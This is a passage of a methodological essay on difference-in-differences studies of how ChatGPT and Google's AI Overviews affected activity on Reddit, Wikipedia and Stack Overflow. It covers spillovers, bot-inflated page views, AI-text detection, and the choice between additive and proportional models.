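| Ordinary communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| "Not safe for work" communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

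The two changes differ by 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the ordinary communities' earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the increase in comments came mainly from more people joining in rather than from the same people writing more. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in posts but don't report the estimate, so readers can't tell how large a change the study could have missed.

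More than a quarter of the estimated gain of 12.6 comments comes from the fall in the comparison group. If AI Overviews caused that fall, for example by pushing ordinary search links further down the page, the estimate is too high. If ordinary communities would have stayed level without AI Overviews, their true gain was 9.2 comments, or 8.7%. A proportional model would put the effect at 22% instead of 12%, because under that model ordinary communities would otherwise have lost 11% of their comments, as the comparison group did.

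The gap was also widening before the August date. It was significantly smaller in May and June than in July, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the American launch. That is plausible, but only four and a half months of their data come from before that launch. Using Rambachan and Roth's method, Zhang and colleagues find that the effect on comments is no longer significant if they allow the gap to drift each month by more than 0.30 times its largest earlier change.

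Some events affected only the comparison group. More than 20 US states passed laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and Pornhub's owner blocked access in most of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the laws don't cover Reddit, and that people shut out of those sites may have gone to Reddit's adult communities. This would have raised comments in the comparison group and made the estimated effect too small.

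By November 2025 the gain had disappeared. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which became available worldwide in August. Reddit had also started checking users' ages in the United Kingdom in late July, but that should have reduced activity in the adult communities and increased the gain, so it can't explain why the gain disappeared.

Ibrahim and Zaki found that informational posts rose by 24% relative to hobby posts by 2024–25. Both groups consist of ordinary communities, so any gain they shared from AI Overviews cancels out. AI Overviews could have contributed to the 24% only by helping informational communities more. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in comments, with a gain of 7.7 a day in fact-based communities and 17.6 in those based on opinions and experience. The changes in search in early 2024 are therefore a better candidate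 than AI Overviews to explain the rise in informational posts.

### When the release changes the comparison group

In the formula, $\tau_C$ stands for spillovers. In this invented example, each group would have had 1,000 posts a month without the release.

| What happens in the comparison group | Change in treated group | Change in comparison group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −150 | 0 | −150 |
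| Some members also turn to the chatbot | −150 | −50 | −100 |
| People from the treated group move in | −150 | +40 | −190 |
| Members write more with the chatbot's help | −150 | +40 | −190 |

Suppose a release causes the treated group to lose 150 posts. If it also causes the comparison group to lose 50, the estimate is −100, which understates the effect on the treated group by a third. If the comparison group instead gains 40 posts from people who left the treated group, those posts are counted twice, and the estimate is −190 although the site as a whole has lost only 110 posts. If all 150 posts had moved to the comparison group, the estimate would be −300 even though the site had lost nothing.

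The last row is possible because a chatbot can help members answer a wider range of other people's questions, as Burtch and colleagues note. If this increased posts in the comparison group and did not affect the treated group, the study would wrongly report that the treated group lost 40 posts.

Researchers can judge the risk of people moving between groups by checking how many belong to both. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found about 98% of people active in Reddit's adult communities didn't appear in ordinary ones, so few are likely to have switched. The risk is greater in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison. Someone who stopped asking for help in r/DIY, an informational community, could easily start posting in r/woodworking, which is in the comparison group. If that happened often, the hobby communities that overlap most with informational ones should have grown faster than the rest.

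### Five kinds of Wikipedia page

An estimate is hard to interpret when the release could have affected every group, as in a study of Wikipedia by Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026). *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* examines almost 25 years of editing on the English edition, using articles as the comparison group for four kinds of page where volunteers organise their work. The table shows the estimated changes at ChatGPT's launch, relative to articles.

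| Type of page | Edits | Editors | New editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of an article | +10.8% | −8.0% | +43.5% |
| Messages between editors | No clear change | No clear change | +52.9% |
| Governance, such as policies | −22% | −12.9% | −19.6% |
| Discussion of governance | −25% | −21.1% | No clear change |

ChatGPT can help people write articles as well as policies, so none of these pages show what would have happened without it. A 22% fall in governance edits relative to article edits could mean that governance edits dropped by 22% while article edits held steady, or that article edits rose by 28% while governance edits held steady. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show how ChatGPT affected article editing. The release also gave editors more to discuss on governance pages, including a long dispute over AI-written text that ended in March 2026 with a decision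 to block it.

The changes may have begun before the launch. The regression gives all five kinds of page the same time trend, so it compares the average gap between them before December 2022 with the average gap afterwards. If two kinds of page had been slowly diverging for years, the estimate would include that divergence as an effect of ChatGPT. Since editing peaked around 2007, edits have fallen by 68% on governance pages and 78% on governance discussions, compared with 55% on articles and 45% on article discussions. The estimated changes in edits to these pages at the launch go in the same directions.

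Reeves and colleagues also ran a regression on month-to-month changes, which allows each kind of page its own trend, and found no lasting change in the trend of edits for any kind. The 22% and 25% figures therefore more likely reflect long-term drift than a sudden effect of ChatGPT, although monthly changes are noisy, so a small lasting effect would be hard to detect.

### Bots counted as readers

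Page-view counts depend on software that separates people from bots. Wikimedia reports that bots make 35% of its page views. If the software counts one in ten of those bot views as human, it records 68.5 human views for every 65 real ones. Fixing the error would then make human readership appear to fall by about 5%.

In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation noticed an unusual rise in apparently human traffic. It revised its detection rules, applied them to traffic from March to August, and found that bots designed to avoid detection had produced much of the rise. After the correction, human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

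The 8% fall is a year-on-year change with no comparison group, so it doesn't separate AI's effect from those of social media, the news and everything else that differed between the two years. The new rules may also have removed hidden bots from the 2025 figures but not from the 2024 ones. If 4% of the "human" views in 2024 came from such bots, the true fall was about 4%.

The measured change in views also depends on the starting year. According to Movement Insights, the Foundation's data team, Wikimedia's sites averaged 18.1 billion views a month in the year to June 2023, 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024 and 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025. The last figure is 7% below the year before but almost the same as two years earlier. Either real traffic was unusually high in the year to June 2024, or that year's average includes views from undetected bots.

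A comparison group removes a counting error only if the error affects both groups equally. Wikimedia notes that crawlers, the bots that copy web pages, visit unpopular pages as well as popular ones. If undetected crawlers add 500 monthly views to every article, an article with 1,000 monthly human views appears to gain 50%, and one with 100,000 appears to gain 0.5%. Comparing the groups' changes in the number of views would remove this error, but comparing their percentage changes would not. Search referrals are probably less affected, since crawlers rarely click on search results.

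Missing data can cause similar errors. Wikimedia lost some page-view data between June 2021 and January 2022, so Movement Insights adjusts its figure for the year to June 2022. Those eight months are about a third of the period before ChatGPT's launch in the earlier study of twelve Wikipedia editions by Reeves, Yin and Simperl. Without a correction, views would appear to rise after the launch even if readership had stayed the same. Comparing editions would remove this false rise only if each had lost the same share of its data.

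### Chatbots counted as writers

Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in Reddit's informational communities. Their post counts rule out a fall larger than 3.4%. For human-written posts to have fallen by 8.3%, the AI-written share of posts would have had to rise about 5.1 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. A 3.4% fall leaves 96.6 of every 100 posts, and removing 5.1% of those leaves about 91.7.

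Ibrahim and Zaki used Fast-DetectGPT, a program that scores text by how predictable its words are to a language model. Because detectors often misjudge individual posts, they compared the changes in each community's average score between 2021–22 and 2024–25 rather than labelling posts as human or machine-written. If the detector always scores one group's writing too high, that error cancels out.

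To convert scores into shares of posts, they had four language models write posts from the titles of 300 real ones. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units higher than human posts on average. Across 274,411 real posts, the score for informational communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities. Dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives an increase of 2.1 percentage points in the share of AI-written posts. The same calculation using posts by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose writing is harder to detect, gives 3.4 points.

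Both figures are below the threshold of 5.1 points, but only the confidence interval based on GPT-4o lies entirely below it, with an upper limit of 4.1. The upper limits for the other three models range from 5.4 to 6.5, so the test makes a hidden fall of 8.3% unlikely but does not rule it out.

Average scores fell in both groups, by 0.102 in informational communities and 0.155 in hobby communities. Attributing the relative rise in informational communities to AI-written posts assumes that both groups' scores would otherwise have fallen equally. A change in who was posting could break that assumption.

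The detector also needs at least 200 characters, which excludes many posts, especially in hobby communities. The share of posts long enough to score rose between the two periods, from 21% to 42% for hobby posts and from 54% to 75% for informational posts. Adjusting for length hardly changes the result, but it can't show whether people or chatbots wrote the shorter posts. The detector may also miss chatbot text that people edited.

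Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same test on 223,775 comments, because people could be asking their own questions and getting AI-written answers. Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected only GPT-4o's comments, so they added a second detector, Binoculars, which could also detect Claude Sonnet 4's. With Binoculars calibrated on GPT-4o, the share of AI-written comments in informational communities changed by −0.5 percentage points relative to hobby communities (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2). Neither detector reliably detected comments by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, so the test could have missed an increase in comments from models like these.

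The test covers 2024–25, when chatbot text should have been more common than in the six months after the launch, so it is most useful for judging the 24% rise in informational posts over the longer period. If 3.4% of all informational posts were extra machine-written ones, human posts would still have risen by about 20% relative to hobby communities.

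## How differences between articles shape the average

Researchers have to summarise a huge number of articles in one figure, although a small share of the articles gets a large share of the views. In the April 2026 data that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used to study AI Overviews, about a tenth of the articles drew more than 40% of the views. In their later data, the average English article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the launch, while the median was 628. The most popular article got 12.5 million in a single month, about 20,000 times the median.

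A 5% loss could mean that total traffic fell by 5% or that a typical article lost 5% of its traffic, and the total and typical losses can be very different. The estimate also depends on how much traffic the researcher assumes popular and obscure articles would have lost without the release.

### The same number of views or the same percentage

In an additive model, parallel trends means that without the AI release, both groups' views would have changed by the same amount. In a proportional model, it means they would have changed by the same percentage. Barkowski (2021) notes in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences* that if one version of the assumption holds, the other fails except in special cases. For group averages, both can hold only if the groups started at the same level or if neither would have changed.

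The April data show how much this matters. The comparison averages below weight each of the four editions by its number of articles.

| Average daily views per article | Before 22 March 2024 | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese | 153.4 | 132.7 | −20.7 | −13.5% |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives −221 views, or 15% of the English average. The proportional version, which *Difference in Differences and Ratio in Ratios* calls a "ratio in ratios", is 0.834 / 0.865 = 0.964, a fall of 3.6%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Poisson estimate from these data is 3.5%.

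Suppose AI Overviews had no effect and every edition lost 13.5% of its views because people read less of Wikipedia in spring and summer. English articles would have lost 197 views and the others 21, so the additive model would report an effect of −176 views. In general, if both groups lose a fraction $g$ of their views, the false effect is

$$-g\,(A_T - A_C),$$

where $A_T$ and $A_C$ are the treated and comparison averages before the release. If the proportional assumption is right, this accounts for about four-fifths of the 221 views.

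The proportional model fails just as badly if the additive assumption is right. If AI Overviews had no effect and every edition lost 20.7 views, English views would fall by 1.4% and the others by 13.5%. The proportional model would then produce an estimate that AI Overviews raised English readership by 14%.

The two kinds of model can even give estimates with opposite signs. McConnell (2024), in *Can't See the Forest for the Logs*, shows that regressions on logarithms and on the original counts can do this when the groups' starting levels differ enough. In the April data, views of the Hindi and Indonesian editions fell by a larger percentage than English views, so a proportional comparison with either Hindi or Indonesian alone would show a gain for English.

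### Which assumption suits page views

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, call the choice between logs and levels an "ever-bothersome question". A researcher would not have to answer it if parallel trends held on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that this happens in essentially three situations:

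- Chance, or something equivalent to it, decided which units belong to the treated group.
- The whole distribution of outcomes in each group would have stayed the same over time.
- Each group is a mixture, in the same proportions, of units that fit the first description and units that fit the second.

None of these describes English and Hindi Wikipedia. Chance did not sort readers into languages, and readership changes with the seasons and the news.

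Roth and Sant'Anna also propose a test. If parallel trends held on every scale, the share of articles in any band of traffic would change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Suppose 20% of comparison articles get 100 to 150 views a day before the release and 12% do afterwards. If only 5% of English articles started in that band, the same 8-point fall would leave −3% there, which is impossible. When they applied the test to American minimum-wage increases between 2007 and 2015, it implied a negative number of workers earning between about $5 and $7 an hour.

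A researcher whose data fail this test has to justify the choice of scale. For page views, a proportional scale is usually easier to defend. A holiday or a change in search rankings affects some share of readers, so an article with ten times as many readers loses about ten times as many views. An additive model suits disturbances that add a fixed number of views to every article, such as undetected crawlers, better.

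If traffic barely changed in either group before the release, both versions of the assumption would fit, so a flat line can't show which one is right. An earlier year with a large seasonal fall would be more informative. If English articles lost nearly ten times as many views as the others between winter and summer of 2022, the additive model is wrong for this comparison.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have defended both models. In April they used the additive model for their main estimate and Poisson as a robustness check. They warned that an ordinary log regression can mislead when the groups differ in scale. They also said to expect a smaller estimate from Poisson, because it measures the average proportional change in views, while the additive model measures the average change in the number of views.

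The gap between 15% and 3.5% arises because the two models give different estimates of how many views English articles would have averaged without AI Overviews, not because the results are in different units. The estimate is 1,437 views under the additive model and 1,261 under the proportional model. The actual average was 1,216, which is 221 views below the first estimate and 45 below the second.

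The later version, which puts the loss of search referrals at about 5%, uses Poisson because it avoids the sign reversal that McConnell describes, reflects total traffic, and can handle zeros. These are good reasons to prefer Poisson to a log regression, but a log regression was never the study's main model. The difference in scale between the editions is a better argument against the additive model.

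### Total traffic or the typical article

Choosing a proportional model does not settle which articles' percentage change it measures. Suppose a site has one article with 90,000 monthly views and nine with 1,000 each, and a chatbot is the only thing that changes those views.

| | Popular article loses 20% | Other nine articles lose 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson model | −18.2% | −1.8% |
| Log regression | −2.2% | −18.2% |

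The log regression averages the proportional changes of the ten articles and counts each article equally, so it describes a typical article. The Poisson model estimates the change in total views:

$$\frac{\sum_i \big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big)}{\sum_i Y_i(0)}$$

The percentage change in total views is the average of the articles' percentage changes, weighted by the views each article would have had without the release. The Wikimedia Foundation would want this figure for predicting total readership. The log regression would be more useful to a researcher who wants to know for how many subjects a chatbot can replace an article.

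Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often use log(1 + views) in the log regression instead. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the result can't be read as a percentage if the event pushes some counts to or from zero. An article that falls from 3 views a day to none changes by −1.4 on this scale, but the same article measured by the month falls from 90 views to none and changes by −4.5. Changing the unit of time can therefore make the estimated effect almost any size.

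Chen and Roth replicated economics papers that used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which has the same problem. In half of those papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%. The problem should be small in Ibrahim and Zaki's study of Reddit, because they left out communities with very few posts. The problem could be serious for daily views of obscure articles in small Wikipedia editions.

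Winsorizing, or capping extreme values, also changes what the estimate describes. If a researcher caps monthly views at 70,000, the popular article in the example is recorded as having 70,000 views both before and after the chatbot's release, so its loss of 18,000 views isn't counted. Lyu and colleagues winsorized views, so their estimate of −29,013 doesn't measure the average loss across all the articles. Multiplying it by the number of similar articles would not give Wikipedia's total loss.

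As a compromise, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran a regression on log(1 + views) with the April data, giving more weight to articles with more English views before the launch. The estimated fall was 8.1%, more than twice the Poisson estimate. Both methods are meant to capture the proportional change in total traffic, so the difference needs an explanation.

The weights may explain part of the gap between the weighted log regression and Poisson estimates. Suppose one article falls from 200 views to 100 after the launch while another rises from 100 to 200. Total views don't change, but the weighted log regression estimates a 21% fall because the first article had twice as many views before the launch and so gets twice the weight. In real data, articles that were briefly in the news before the launch have the same effect, unless their other language editions had equally large bursts of views.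 The weighted regression also divides an article's comparison weight equally among its other editions, whereas Poisson gives more influence to the editions with more views.

### Which subjects lost readers

An average can also hide differences between subjects. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran separate regressions on the April data for four broad subjects. Calculations from one set of results in an appendix, estimated without fixed effects, show that English views fell by 19.6% for culture but only 7.4% for science and technology. These are raw falls in English readership, because the regressions have no term for the change in the comparison editions. The main regressions for each subject do subtract the comparison group's loss.

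| Subject | Raw fall in English views | Additive estimate | Rough proportional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | −19.6% | −18.6% | −9% |
| Geography | −16.6% | −12.5% | +3% |
| History and Society | −9.9% | −9.2% | About 0 |
| Science and technology | −7.4% | −6.9% | About 0 |

Subtracting the comparison group's loss makes little difference in the additive model because the other editions had few views. The last column is recalculated using the comparison losses implied by the other two columns. In Geography, for example, the comparison articles lost about 34 of their 179 daily views, or 19%, while English articles lost a slightly smaller share, 16.6%.

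The additive estimates suggest that AI Overviews reduced readership in every subject. The proportional estimates put nearly all of the loss in Culture, which presumably includes films, television and sport. Readership of these subjects follows release dates and tournaments, some of which differ between languages. The proportional estimates are rough and have no standard errors, so the small rise in Geography may be noise. Still, the additive ranking is not a reliable guide to which subjects are vulnerable.

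### Popular programming languages

Differences within Stack Overflow raise a similar problem of scale. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined 69 tags, which label posts by programming language. Because the comparison forums don't use the same tags, the researchers fitted a straight-line trend to each tag's weekly posts, adjusted for the month of the year, and estimated how much the slope changed after ChatGPT's launch.

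To compare large and small tags, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues subtracted each tag's average before the launch from its weekly posts and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much those posts varied. The changes in slope ranged from −0.25 to +0.03 standard deviations a week. At −0.25 a week, a tag would be about six standard deviations below its earlier trend after 25 weeks. Python and JavaScript were among the tags that fell most. Across the 69 tags, posts about languages used in more projects on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to fall more, with a correlation of −0.45. Programmers' salaries showed no clear relationship with the falls.

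This fits the idea that ChatGPT is a better substitute where it had more code to learn from, and Burtch and colleagues found a similar pattern. But dividing by the standard deviation could produce such a correlation even if every language lost the same percentage of its posts, because small tags usually vary more from week to week relative to their size. Suppose one tag averages 10,000 weekly posts with a standard deviation of 500, and another averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If both lose 20% of their posts, the first falls by four standard deviations and the second by one.

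Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences regression comparing more and less popular programming languages, which confirmed that posts fell more for the popular ones. This is better evidence if the regression measures posts in logarithms, as their main one does. Even then, it would not rule out the influence of beginners, who may favour popular languages.

### Using the whole range of scores

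The Stack Overflow analysis uses the full range of language popularity, whereas Lyu and colleagues split their similarity scores at the median. If the scores follow a bell curve and the effect grows linearly with the score, the split loses as much precision as discarding about 36% of the data. Splitting the scores also makes it impossible to tell whether the loss of readers grows gradually with similarity or occurs only once the chatbot's article is very close to Wikipedia's.

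A researcher can use the score itself by replacing the treated-group indicator in the standard regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta\,(\text{Score}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\beta$ is the change in views associated with a one-unit higher score. Losses that rise steadily with the score would be more persuasive evidence than a single gap between two groups, much as a link between lung cancer and the number of cigarettes smoked is more persuasive than a difference between smokers and non-smokers.

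To interpret $\beta$ as the effect of similarity, however, a researcher needs more than ordinary parallel trends. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, call the assumption needed "strong" parallel trends. Here it means that if ChatGPT had reproduced high-scoring articles as badly as low-scoring ones, the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average.

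Suppose articles about celebrities score 0.9 and lose 100 views, while articles about villages score 0.7 and lose 20. If ChatGPT had reproduced the celebrity articles only as well as the village ones, they would still have lost 60 views, because people mostly want a celebrity's age. The gap of 80 views then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{(100 - 60)}_{\text{effect of the higher score}} + \underbrace{(60 - 20)}_{\text{difference between the articles}} = 80$$

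A regression on the score would attribute all 80 views to similarity. Trends from before the launch can't reveal this mistake, because ChatGPT wasn't yet affecting either kind of article. Splitting the scores at the median has the same problem, because it also compares articles with different scores.

Callaway and colleagues also show that the usual regression typically gives most weight to scores near the average. If ChatGPT replaces only the articles it reproduces best, $\beta$ would be a poor summary of the average response. Dividing the articles into five bands and plotting the change in each would reveal such a threshold, although each band's estimate would be noisier. Comparing bands within the same subject would make the strong parallel trends assumption more believable.

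### Seven months of one article

Lyu and colleagues' main regression includes up to seven monthly observations per article, so its 6,060 observations come from at least 866 articles and at most the 2,206 in their sample. An article that is unusually popular in one month tends to stay popular in the next, so the second month adds little new information.

If each article contributes $m$ months and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be with independent months by a factor of

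$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With seven months and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.2 and the standard error is about 1.5 times as large. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 2.4 times as large. Lyu and colleagues' estimate for views is 4.2 standard errors from zero, so it would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the correlation were above about 0.6. A correlation that high is possible because their regression has no separate constant for each article to account for its lasting popularity.

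This formula exaggerates the problem for articles with data from both before and after the launch. A lasting difference in popularity affects their views in both periods, so part of it cancels out. But most of the observations probably come from articles with data from only one period.

Researchers usually handle this by clustering the standard errors by article, which allows for correlation between observations of the same article. Lyu and colleagues' confidence intervals for different age limits use the HC1 correction, which doesn't allow for this correlation. They don't say which kind of standard error they used for the main estimate. Rerunning the regression with clustered errors would take minutes and would show how much of the apparent precision comes from treating repeated observations of an article as independent.

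Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cluster standard errors by article and by date. Clustering by date allows for shocks that affect many articles at once, such as a holiday. The April version has 52,262 articles and 292 days. The later version has far more articles but only 13 months, which is too few for standard errors clustered by month to be reliable.

Neither kind of clustering accounts for a change that affects the whole English edition for several months. If English-speaking readers used Wikipedia less in the second half of 2024 for a reason unrelated to AI, hundreds of thousands of English articles would show the decline, and the estimate would look very precise. The later study's German comparison has about 13 million observations, but they come from only two editions, English and German.
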